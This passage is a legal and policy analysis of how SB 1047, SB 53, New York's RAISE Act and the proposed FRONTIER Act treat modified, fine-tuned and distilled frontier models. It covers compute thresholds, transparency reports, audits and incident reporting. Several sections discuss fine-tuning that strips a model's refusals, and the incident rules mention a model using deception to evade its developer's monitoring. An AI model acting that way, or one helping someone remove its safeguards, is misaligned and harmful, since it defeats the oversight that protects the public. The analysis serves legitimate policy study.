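The changes that worried SB 1047's supporters take far less compute. By the Assembly committee's figure, a model's behavior starts to change after roughly 200,000 tokens, which comes to 4.8×10^17 operations here. SB 1047's threshold is more than 60 million times higher.

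### Adapters, merges, quantized copies and distilled models

Many modifiers save money by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leaving the original weights unchanged. Training still runs each token forward and backward through the whole model, but it skips calculating changes to the original weights, so it takes about four operations per parameter for each token instead of six. For 1 billion tokens, that is 1.6×10^21 operations. If a modifier put only the adapter's parameters into the formula, the result would be nearly 70 times too low for an adapter with 1 percent as many parameters as the model.

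Merging and quantizing take almost no compute. Averaging two versions of the 400-billion-parameter model needs about three operations per parameter, or roughly 10^12 in total, and simple quantizing needs about as many. But low compute does not mean the work is trivial. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a small model whose developers trained one version to follow instructions and another for science and mathematics. They merged the two by "task arithmetic", which adds together the changes each round of training made to the weights, and then refined the result by distillation from several models.

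Distillation is harder to count because the definitions leave it unclear whether generating the training data counts as training. Suppose a firm trains a new 40-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens of the larger model's answers. The training takes 4.8×10^23 operations, and generating the answers takes about 1.6×10^24, more than three times as much. Even the combined total is far below every threshold. At the 2024 price of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, the two steps would cost about $1.5 million, so even New York's abandoned distillation test, with its $5 million floor, would not have covered the new model.

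| Change to the 400-billion-parameter model | Modifier's own operations | Who answers under SB 1047 | Frontier developer under SB 53, own compute | Frontier developer under SB 53, inherited compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized copy | About 10^12 | Original developer | No | Probably not |
| Average of two versions | About 10^12 | Original developer | No | Probably not |
| Adapter, 1 billion tokens | 1.6×10^21 | Original developer | No | Yes |
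| Full fine-tune, 1 billion tokens | 2.4×10^21 | Original developer | No | Yes |
| Full fine-tune, 20 trillion tokens | 4.8×10^25 | Modifier, if it spent over $10 million | No | Yes |
| Full fine-tune, 42 trillion tokens | Just over 10^26 | Modifier, if it spent over $10 million | Yes | Yes |
| New 40-billion-parameter distilled model | 4.8×10^23, plus generation | Nobody | No | Probably not |

Someone who only quantizes a model or averages weights would probably fall outside SB 53, even if the original model's compute counted toward their total, because a frontier developer must have "trained" a model. Only the two largest fine-tunes would exceed the European one-third threshold.

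A company can also use distillation for just one part of training its own model. Fortune (2026) reports that the US company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, a later Moonshot model, to generate early training data for Inkling, which it released in July 2026. Inkling could hardly be called a modified version of Kimi K2.5, and none of these tests clearly adds Kimi K2.5's training compute to Inkling's total.

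### What 3×10^25 operations cost

Whether SB 1047's $10 million test added anything to its compute test depends on the price of chips. Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates the compute behind AI models, starts from a chip's peak speed when it converts operations into dollars. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 9.9×10^14 operations a second. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that speed, which is plausible, each chip performs about 1.4×10^18 operations an hour. At that rate, 3×10^25 operations take about 21 million chip-hours.

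At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, the computing would cost $42 million. The 2024 estimate implies a cost of about $21 million. A modifier could reach the compute threshold without spending $10 million only if an hour on an H100 cost less than about 47 cents, or if newer chips did the same work as cheaply. The spending test therefore protected few modifiers at 2024 prices but would have protected more as computing became cheaper.

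The $100 million test for the original model was much more sensitive to price. At $2 an hour, the 400-billion-parameter model would have cost about $169 million to train, and SB 1047 would have covered it. At the 2024 estimate, it would have cost $84 million, and neither the original developer nor any modifier would have had duties under the act. SB 53 and the amended New York act avoid this problem because they have no compute-cost test.

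### Open-weight models below the threshold

The 400-billion-parameter example assumes an open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but no such model appears in the published estimates. Epoch AI lists compute estimates beside scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Release | Weights | Estimated training compute | Index score |
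|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | Open | 3.8×10^25 | 129.1 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | Closed | 3.8×10^26 | 137.7 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | Closed | 3.5×10^26 | 139.2 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0×10^26, speculative | 147.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Open | 4.9×10^24 | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6×10^25, speculative | 150.0 |
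| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2×10^24 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | Open | 5.8×10^24 | 148.2 |

Llama 3.1 405B appears to have the highest estimate of any open-weight model, at 38 percent of the threshold. The newer open-weight models in the table are at 4 to 6 percent. According to Fortune, Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum that the company could not "simply scale up compute" and had to focus on efficiency.

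Moonshot has since released a much larger model, Kimi K3, whose weights came out in July 2026. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* lists 2.78 trillion parameters, of which 104.2 billion are active for each token. Kimi K3 would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, ten times as many as Kimi K2 was trained on. The same article lists 49 billion active parameters for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so that model would have needed about 340 trillion tokens. Both models are therefore probably below the threshold, though reinforcement learning would add to their compute.

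If xAI published the weights of Grok 3, anyone could download and modify a model with an estimated 3.5 times the threshold compute. When xAI released the weights of Grok 2 in August 2025, Elon Musk said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*, and he repeated the promise in February 2026, according to TechBriefly (2026). Epoch's table, which has entries as late as May 2026, still lists Grok 3 as available only through xAI's own service.

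Until something like that happens, these acts do not cover the models that third parties can modify most freely. SB 1047's derivative rule would not have applied to any open-weight model in the table. SB 53 does not require a transparency report for any of them either, even if the developer qualifies as a frontier developer because of another model, as OpenAI probably does because of GPT-4.5. A hospital group would struggle to find an open-weight frontier model to fine-tune. For now, the dispute over whose compute counts matters mainly for closed models that customers fine-tune on the original developer's computers.

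Much everyday fine-tuning is even further below the threshold. Hugging Face's *AI's Never Just One Thing* describes older speech models that people routinely fine-tune for new languages and that would now cost at most a few thousand dollars to train. A large company that hosts a modified version of Kimi K3 is more likely to meet a threshold in Moonshot's licence than in a frontier act. The licence, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, applies a special term to companies that sell access to hosted models. Once such a company and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in 12 months, it must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3 or its "derivative works".

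### Whether compute still tracks capability

Compute is a convenient threshold because a company can estimate it before training starts, whereas it can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. However, compute is useful as a measure of risk only if models trained with more compute are also more capable.

Among similar models released at the same time, those trained with more compute are generally more capable. Meta released several sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same day in July 2024. The 405-billion-parameter version used about 32 times as much compute as the 8-billion-parameter version and scored 129.1 on Epoch's index, compared with 115.5 for the smaller model.

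The relationship between compute and scores is much weaker across models from different dates and developers. In March 2025, Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 131.1, slightly above the largest Llama 3.1, with about one seventeenth of the compute. Kimi K2.5 used perhaps one 86th as much compute as Grok 4, and their scores are too close to separate given Epoch AI's margins of error. Some of these compute figures are weak evidence. When developers disclose too little, Epoch sometimes infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores, so comparing the two would be partly circular. The Kimi figure is more reliable because Moonshot published the size and token count of the model's predecessor.

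Better methods explain part of the change. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* puts K3's gain in training efficiency over K2 at about 2.5 times. A developer using the newer methods could then match a K2-style model trained with 10^26 operations with only 4×10^25, well below the threshold.

Distillation may explain another part, since it lets a developer benefit from compute someone else used. Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* reports that White House officials have accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to make K3, and that Moonshot had not publicly responded. If the accusation is true, some of K3's ability comes from Anthropic's training run, and K3's own compute total understates the compute that contributed to it.

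More compute may still give a model a lead, but a short one. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Some open-weight models can already do work that could obviously be misused. Epoch's *Open-weight models* summarizes an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes had reached users. Epoch estimates that training GLM-4.7, an earlier model in the series, took 4.4×10^24 operations. GLM 5.3 would have needed more than 20 times that much to be a frontier model under SB 53.

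In its analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited DeepSeek's R1 as an example of a modern frontier model. But Epoch estimates that training the original R1 took 3.5×10^24 operations, too few for the bill to cover it. The threshold is better at identifying companies that spend heavily on training than at identifying every model that could be dangerous.

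### Cursor's Composer models

Modifiers sometimes do more training than the original developer. Cursor, a San Francisco company that sells an AI code editor, launched a coding model called Composer 2 on March 19, 2026. Its announcement did not say that the model was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Co-founder Aman Sanger later called the omission "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. A user on X revealed the connection by posting a screenshot that identified the base model. Moonshot then congratulated Cursor and described its work as continued pretraining and large-scale reinforcement learning through an authorized commercial partnership, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026).

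Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, said that about a quarter of the "compute spent on the final model" came from the base model, according to his post as quoted in *Cursor Admits New AI Coding Model Is Built on Moonshot's Kimi* (2026). The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead reports this as a share of pretraining. If Epoch's figure of 5.8×10^24 operations for Kimi K2.5 is right, Cursor added about 1.7×10^25, for a total of 2.3×10^25. In May, Cursor released Composer 2.5 on the same base. *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share of that model's compute at 85 percent, which implies about 3.3×10^25 operations from Cursor and 3.9×10^25 in total.

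These totals are rough. With 32 billion active parameters, 1.7×10^25 operations would correspond to about 90 trillion training tokens, nearly six times as many as Kimi K2's pretraining used. That is hard to believe for a specialized coding model, so Cursor's figure probably either includes the compute used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning or measures something like chip time.

The result under American law is the same even if the estimates are off by a factor of two. Neither Composer model reaches 10^26 operations, so neither makes Cursor a frontier developer on either reading of SB 53. SB 1047 would not have covered them either. Cursor's estimated work on Composer 2.5 exceeds 3×10^25 operations, but that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a covered model, and Kimi K2.5 was far too small to be one.

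Under the EU guidelines, Cursor would very probably count as the provider of a new model, assuming Composer is general-purpose enough to qualify. Robinson's fraction implies that Cursor used about three times as much compute as the original developer, which is nine times the one-third threshold. This calculation doesn't require an estimate of the total compute.

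## What the original developer must assess and publish before release

Most people who modify a frontier model have no duties under the state laws, so the public depends heavily on what the original developer does before release. SB 1047 would have required the developer to include later modification in its testing and to hold back a model that posed an unreasonable risk. New York's legislature passed similar rules in June 2025 but replaced them nine months later. SB 53 and the amended New York act instead require developers to publish how they manage risk, and leave the choice of tests and the decision to release mostly to them.

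### What SB 53 requires

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its frontier models. Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A large developer's report must summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A smaller developer's report can contain little more than the release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

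The act, as reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), lists ten subjects that a framework must address. They include how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews both before deploying the model. Another is how it protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer", which concerns theft and tampering by outsiders or disloyal employees. None of the ten mentions changes made by people the company has chosen to give the model to.

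The definitions nevertheless give a reason to think a framework should cover those changes. To "deploy" a frontier model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. "Catastrophic risk" includes a foreseeable and material risk that deploying a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. If a company publishes weights and can foresee that someone will train away the model's refusals and use it to build a biological weapon, the risk comes from the deployment. The modified version is probably still a frontier model, because the original training run counts toward its compute. A framework that considered only the unmodified model would therefore omit part of the risk the act defines.

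But this argument creates only a weak duty to test. The act requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each subject but does not specify any test. A company could write that it tests every model in the form it releases. The Attorney General could object that this ignores a foreseeable risk, but would have to base a duty to assess that risk on a provision that requires only a description. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill in September 2025 as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. The word "whether" suggests that a company could comply by saying that it does not.

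SB 53 also covers fewer disasters than SB 1047 did. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded human control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. In the earlier example, a small group fine-tuned an open-weight model and used it to do $600 million of damage to a power grid. That attack could have counted as a critical harm under SB 1047. Under SB 53, a developer's framework can leave out such an attack because the damage is below the threshold. Even at $2 billion, the attack would not count if people had directed the model throughout.

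### Releasing a model despite bad test results

SB 53's rules on frameworks and transparency reports do not forbid any release. If a company found that a few hundred training examples were enough to make its model help with a pathogen, it could review the finding, summarize it in the transparency report and publish the weights the same day. Its framework must describe how it reviews such findings when deciding whether to deploy, but the act does not require a particular decision.

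A large frontier developer must comply with its own framework. If the framework commits the company to test fine-tuned versions, or to keep the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model private, breaking that commitment violates the act and carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million. Two companies could therefore release equally dangerous models, and only the one that had promised to be more careful would have broken the law. This gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague, although critics can see and criticize vague commitments.

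A company can also change its framework, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. The act does not require it to publish the change before acting on it, so it could apparently drop a commitment, release a model that the old framework would have ruled out, and publish the new framework a few weeks later. This would be legally risky because the old framework would still be on the company's website and could mislead readers about what the company was doing.

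The ban on misleading statements probably protects the public more than any specific rule about modification. A frontier developer of any size may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Suppose a company publishes a model's weights and writes that the risk is low because the model refuses to discuss weapons. If its own researchers know that cheap fine-tuning removes the refusals, the statement could mislead readers about the release as a whole. But the ban exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, and a company that has never tested whether fine-tuning removes the refusals can use that defense more easily than one that has, so the ban does more to discourage false reassurance than to encourage testing.

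A report may come too late to affect an open-weight model, because people may have downloaded thousands of copies before anyone has read it. With a hosted model, an outsider who finds a weakness in the report can still press the company to change the service. The company may also redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, as long as it describes and justifies the redaction and keeps the full version for five years. It would often have good reason to redact the details of tests that involve hostile fine-tuning, because those details could help someone repeat the fine-tuning. Outsiders might then learn that the company ran a test but not how hard it tried.

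### Publishing the weights of an existing model

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report only if a model is new or substantially modified. This leaves a gap when a company releases the weights of a model it has offered only as a service. For example, Elon Musk has promised to release the weights of Grok 3. Anyone could then modify the model, but it would be the same model that xAI already offers, so on a plain reading of SB 53, xAI would not need to publish a transparency report for the release, even though it would be giving up control of the model.

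The reporting duty applies to a new or substantially modified model, and an old model does not become new because people can do more with it. This is true even if deploying a model for modification is different from deploying it for use, as one could argue from the definition, which lists them separately. A large developer's framework has to explain how the company decides when a model is "substantially modified enough" to need another report. A careful company could treat the release of weights as enough, but the act does not require it to.

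The same gap affects closed models. If a company lets customers fine-tune a model that they could previously only query, it changes what they can do with the model but not the model itself.

The FRONTIER Act would largely close this gap, because it defines a "substantial modification" as a change in how a model is deployed. The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives gives the release of weights, a new fine-tuning capability, and a new feature as examples, as long as the change makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. A frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report before or at the time of such a change. The report would describe the change and include the assessments the company made under its framework, with their results. If xAI published the weights of Grok 3 under this rule, it would almost certainly need a new report.

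Under this definition, a company could still argue that a particular change did not require a new assessment. That claim would be hard to defend for the weights of a frontier model, but easier for a fine-tuning service that accepted only screened data from a few customers. The Commerce Department would have to settle such cases in its criteria.

The bill may also leave the opposite gap. If a company retrains its model to be much better at virology and offers it through the same service, it has changed the model but not obviously how it is deployed. The new ability might count as a "new feature", or the result might count as a new model. SB 53's phrase "a substantially modified version" covers this case more naturally. A complete definition would include both changes to a model and changes in who can modify it.

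### New York's release bar

The version of the RAISE Act that New York passed in June 2025 was much closer to SB 1047. Under the New York State Senate text, a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an ...". The developer also had to put appropriate safeguards against that risk in place before deployment. Publishing the test results did not satisfy these requirements.

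The act required a safety and security protocol, much as SB 1047 had. The protocol had to describe in detail how the developer would test whether the model posed an unreasonable risk. The tests also had to consider whether someone could increase that risk by modifying the model, combining it with other software or using it to create another frontier model. Because the developer had to implement the protocol, it in effect had to test for the risks of later modification. It also had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to replicate them, and keep the records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years.

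For an open-weight model, whether someone could modify it to increase the risk is an easy question, because the answer is nearly always yes. The harder question is whether the resulting risk would be unreasonable, and here the definition of critical harm narrowed the bar. It covered at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or from a model committing a serious crime without meaningful human intervention. If another person caused the harm, it counted only when three conditions were met:

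- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm;
- the other person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities;
- a different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

Suppose a terrorist group fine-tunes an open-weight model and uses it to make a pathogen. The developer could argue that it was foreseeable that someone would remove the model's refusals, but not probable that anyone would then build a weapon. It could add that no known design keeps an open-weight model safe after determined fine-tuning. The state could reply that keeping the weights private is a security measure that would have prevented this use. The text does not settle who is right. If the developer's argument succeeded, the bar would have been weakest for the models that strangers can change most easily.

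Still, the prohibition covered a company's own use of a model as well as its release, and the penalties went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A company that knew its model became dangerous after cheap fine-tuning would have needed a strong argument for publishing the weights, and a company that had not checked would have broken the testing rules.

The amendment removed all of this. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, legislators introduced it on January 6, 2026. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) records that the Senate passed it on January 28 and the Assembly on March 11. The text of the companion bill from the New York State Senate does not include the release bar, the duty to have safeguards, the requirement to test for modification, or the duty to keep test records that others could use to replicate the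 work. The maximum penalties fell to $1 million and $3 million.

Hochul's objection that the original act lacked "adequate specificity", quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, applies more to the release bar than to most of the act. A company deciding whether to publish weights would have had to predict what a court would call an unreasonable risk, with almost no precedent to go on. Laws often rely on courts to make such standards more specific over time, but that works badly for events that may happen once or never. The legislature dropped both the release bar and the duty to test for modification, though it could have kept the duty, which is far more specific.

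The replacement is very slightly stronger than SB 53. New York's frameworks must describe "in detail" how a large frontier developer "handles" each subject, while California's must describe how it "approaches" each one. The Department of Financial Services could use its rulemaking power to ask for detail about fine-tuning by others. It would have more trouble using that power to restore the release bar, because the legislature has just removed it.

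Both legislatures echoed the older approach in their statements of purpose, writing that collective safety will depend partly on frontier developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. But neither act requires such care before a release.

### Why California turned to disclosure

California's change of approach began with Newsom's veto message, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes in its July 2025 analysis of SB 53. Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe and that developers should have to adopt safety protocols, but he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment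 and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led the group.

The working group started from the fact that developers know more about their models than anyone else. It compared them to tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused cancer and concealed it. If governments and outside experts could see what the developers knew, they could make better policy without first deciding which safeguards to require. Disclosure was also a way to avoid what the group called the evidence dilemma, in which rules made too early may prove useless and rules made after the evidence is clear may come too late. Disclosure costs less than most safeguards and produces some of the missing evidence.

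The group also reasoned that information about a model's risks and safeguards helps other companies in the supply chain decide how to "modify or implement safety practices". A hospital that fine-tunes a model could check, for example, whether the original developer had found that the model's refusals weaken after training on medical texts. It could then run its own tests or add a filter. A careful modifier may find this information more useful than a rule that makes the original developer responsible for the result.

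However, the tobacco comparison doesn't work as well for modification. Tobacco companies had done the research and hidden the results, whereas a developer has to fine-tune its own model and measure what changes to learn what strangers could do with it. A duty to disclose assessments produces nothing if the company never makes them. The duty may even discourage testing, because a company that finds a problem has to summarize it in public and can avoid this by not looking.

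The working group recognized part of this difficulty. It wrote that the value of developers' transparency is "naturally limited by the information these developers have", and it recommended independent third-party assessments because it thought outsiders could be more numerous, have more varied expertise and have fewer commercial ties. Outside researchers are well placed to study open-weight models because they can fine-tune them freely. But unless the developer gives them early access, they can start only after the model is released, too late for their findings to affect the release.

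The July draft of SB 53 followed the group's reasoning more closely than the act does. It would have required developers to say how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments, how long outside testers had access before release and what limits the company had placed on them. If a deployment would pose a catastrophic risk, the developer would also have had to explain why it was going ahead, how it had reached the decision and where its assessments fell short. The draft assumed that a company might deploy such a model, so it did not bar release. But a company that published weights after bad results from fine-tuning would have had to defend the decision in public.

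The committee then proposed further amendments. One would have required annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. Another would have required developers to disclose whether they could fully shut down a model, but only if they kept control of it, because the committee recognized that nobody can shut down an open-weight model.

By September, the bill no longer required the audits, the explanation of risky deployments or the details of outsiders' access. The committee's second analysis attributes the narrowing to opposition concerns and lists simpler disclosures and the removal of the audits among the changes. The turn to disclosure was therefore based partly on the working group's good reasons for asking for information before imposing standards. Those reasons did not support dropping independent checks on that information, and that change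 was a political concession made to help pass the bill.

### Audits of a company's own promises

The committee's July analysis also said that New York's act required independent audits and called this perhaps the most important difference between the two bills. But the version that passed has no audit requirement, and the analysis links to an earlier print of the bill. The California act and the amended New York act don't require audits either, although both require large developers to describe how they use third parties. Illinois' SB 315 does require audits.

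The FRONTIER Act would require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment could not depend on the result. The auditor would need access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records. It would report whether the developer had substantially complied with its framework, describe any material departures and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

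This kind of audit makes a company's promises more reliable but doesn't improve them. If a company commits in its framework to fine-tuning every open-weight model on dangerous biological material before release and measuring the result, an auditor can find out whether it did. If the framework doesn't cover modification, the company can pass the audit without having considered it.

The bill's rulemaking provision could matter more. Within 180 days of enactment, the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks. These rules would have to address each subject that the bill lists, and nothing in the bill's description of the rules prevents them from requiring developers to test fine-tuned versions before publishing weights. Since large developers must comply with their frameworks, such a rule would restore the duty to test for modification.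 But the Under Secretary could equally well write rules that never mention fine-tuning.

The bill also defines catastrophic risk a little more broadly than SB 53, by including help with a "cyber weapon" if that help is not publicly available. A framework would therefore have to consider people who direct a modified model in a cyberattack. The threshold of more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage would still apply.

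### Licensed verifiers and the duty of care

The FRONTIER Act would require "very large" frontier developers to hire an independent verification organization. A developer is "very large" if, with its affiliates, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. The Commerce Department would license each verifier after approving its methods and its independence from the AI industry. The verifier would judge whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, so it could find a framework inadequate even if the company had followed it fully.

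The verifier would report to the company and the government at least every six months and recommend corrections. The company would have 14 days to say how it had responded or planned to respond, and the verifier would have another week to give an opinion on whether that was enough. The company would then send the government a summary of the findings and the opinion. If new information or a change to a model invalidated an earlier favorable finding, the verifier would have seven days to submit a supplemental report.

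The verifier's standard is similar in some ways to SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, since both require an outsider to weigh a model's risk against other considerations. The verifier must judge whether a company's measures are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A verifier who applied this test to an open-weight model could hardly ignore what people would do to it after release. The bill's section on verifiers mentions risks from releasing models "for use by third parties" but not modification, though the bill's general definition of "deploy" includes modification.

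The two standards can still lead to different results. Reasonable care usually depends on whether a precaution was worth taking. A company that skipped a cheap and effective safeguard was careless, even if its model did far more good than harm. The FRONTIER Act compares the benefits of the whole model with its risks. Suppose a model brings large benefits as a hosted service, and publishing its weights adds a small benefit and a considerable risk. The reasonable care test would focus on the decision to publish. The bill's test could allow publication, because the total benefits might still outweigh the total risk. A demanding verifier might examine the release separately, and the Commerce Department could ask for that in its rules, but the definition does not require it.

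The bill also does not require a very large developer to meet the standard. It penalizes listed violations, such as failing to hire a verifier, refusing access or misrepresenting facts in a response, but rejecting the verifier's recommendations is not one of them. The company must describe what it will do about the recommendations, and an unconvincing description leads to an unfavorable opinion that goes to the government. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can issue an emergency order. Otherwise, the company can proceed without adopting the recommendations.

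The company also does not need the verifier's approval before each release, so it could publish a model's weights between two reports. The government could order an extra assessment at any time, including before a release that it knew about, but that power alone would not make the company wait for the result. The verifier can influence the decision earlier by objecting to the framework's provisions on releases. It would also have a reason to be strict, because it could lose its license if it failed to identify inadequate safeguards in a model it had verified.

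The FRONTIER Act would therefore bring back SB 1047's outside judgment of whether a company's precautions are good enough, which was one part of its duty of care, but not the obligation to act on that judgment before release. A critical report a few months after release could still lead to better safeguards for hosted models, but for open-weight models the bill would work only if the verifier objected before the company published the weights.

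The table applies each measure to the same large company, which wants to publish the weights of a frontier model.

| Law or bill | If the company never tested fine-tuned versions | If its tests showed an unreasonable risk after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Violation | Could not release the model |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Violation | Could not release the model |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | No violation, unless its framework promised the tests | Could release, if its framework allowed this and it did not mislead the public |
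| FRONTIER Act | No violation, unless its framework or federal rules required the tests | Could release on similar terms, but a verifier could object if the company was very large, and the government could intervene if the risk was imminent |

### Disclosure in practice

Leading developers were publishing risk assessments before any state required them. In its findings for SB 53, the California Legislature described frameworks as an established industry practice, but added that some companies' reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. The committee similarly complained that model cards, the documents companies publish with new models, vary widely in detail, which can make one model look safer than another only because its developer said less.

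Two examples in the committee's July analysis show that such documents can contain real warnings. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro said that the model had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, and that revisions in the next few months might reach the critical level. OpenAI's April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini said that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Both companies released the models anyway but kept the weights private. These warnings concern the developers' own models and plans, but they are also relevant to modification, because a model just below a threshold may need only a modest amount of further training to cross it.

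Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested what a hostile modifier with good resources might do with them. Its researchers fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking competitions in which it had to break into practice systems. They then compared the results with those of other open-weight models and o3.

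The fine-tuned model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance what was already available. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

OpenAI had warned a few months earlier that o3 was nearly able to help novices with biological threats, so doing worse than o3 may leave only a small margin. The comparison with other open models depends on what other companies have already released, so each release makes the next one look less significant. The tests also covered two fields and one team's best effort, while modifiers can keep working on downloaded weights for years with better methods and data.

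Even so, the tests partly answer the Assembly committee's 2024 question about SB 1047, which was whether a developer could guarantee a model's safety after extensive retraining. OpenAI could not guarantee that, but it could estimate what a skilled attacker would achieve and use the estimate to decide whether to publish. SB 1047 and the June 2025 RAISE Act would have required large developers to account for later modification when testing any covered model. Neither bill would have covered gpt-oss-120b, because its estimated training compute is far below the threshold.

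SB 53 would not have required the tests either, even for a larger model, unless OpenAI had promised them in its framework.

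## What the original developer must do after someone else changes the model

A transparency report describes a model at its release, but other people may modify the model later. While the California Legislature was still considering SB 53, *More on SB 53* asked whether the original developer would then have to write a new report. The bill required one for each new frontier model and each "substantially modified version" of an existing one, but it didn't specify whose modifications counted.

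The newsletter post argued that original developers could not carry out such a duty. A developer might not know that someone had modified its model. Even if it knew, it would need the modifier to explain the change, and the modifier might refuse or, with an open-weight model, be anonymous. The developer could then face fines for something outside its control. The post proposed adding a sentence clarifying that modifications by unaffiliated third parties created no new reporting duties for the original developer.

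### Who has to publish a new report

The Legislature did not add the sentence, but the enacted text has mostly the same effect. In AGORA's copy, a frontier developer must publish its report "before, or concurrently with, deploying" the new or modified model. The natural reading is that the company that deploys the model writes the report. If a third party downloads a model, retrains it and posts the result, that third party deploys the new version, not the original developer. The deadline supports this reading, because a company cannot publish a report by the time of a release it doesn't know about.

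The original developer would owe a report if it deployed a third party's modified version of its model. Suppose a university group fine-tunes an open-weight frontier model to be far better at chemistry, and the original developer offers the result through its own service. The developer is then deploying a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model, regardless of who did the training. In this respect the enacted wording is better than the newsletter's proposed fix, which would have let the developer argue that it owed no report because an unaffiliated group had made the change. Under that fix, a company might even have paid an independent contractor to retrain its models and released them without reports.

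Fine-tuning services are a harder case because the customer chooses the training data, but the original developer trains the model on its own computers and then makes it available to the customer. Under a literal reading, the developer deploys a modified version each time. Most of these changes are too small to be "substantial", and a large developer decides in its own framework how much modification calls for a new report. But if a customer paid for a very large training run, the developer could have to report on a model that only that customer would use. The newsletter's sentence would have helped only if a court regarded the customer as the one who modified the model.

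Some heavily modified models will have no report from anyone. In the earlier example, the firm that gave a published model 40 percent more training does not have to report on the new version if only its own compute counts. The original developer does not have to either, because it did not deploy that version. The public would have only the report on the original model, which might not accurately describe what the new one can do.

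SB 53 does not require a developer to update that report when outsiders discover something new, but the ban on misleading statements limits what the developer can keep claiming. A developer that reasonably wrote that its model's refusals withstand fine-tuning would struggle to defend repeating the claim after a researcher published a cheap way to remove them.

### Which incidents a developer must report

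A frontier developer also has to tell the state about a "critical safety incident" involving one of its frontier models. SB 53 recognizes four kinds:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or unauthorized modification or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
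- a model's use of deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The developer must report the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's amended act sets a deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days.

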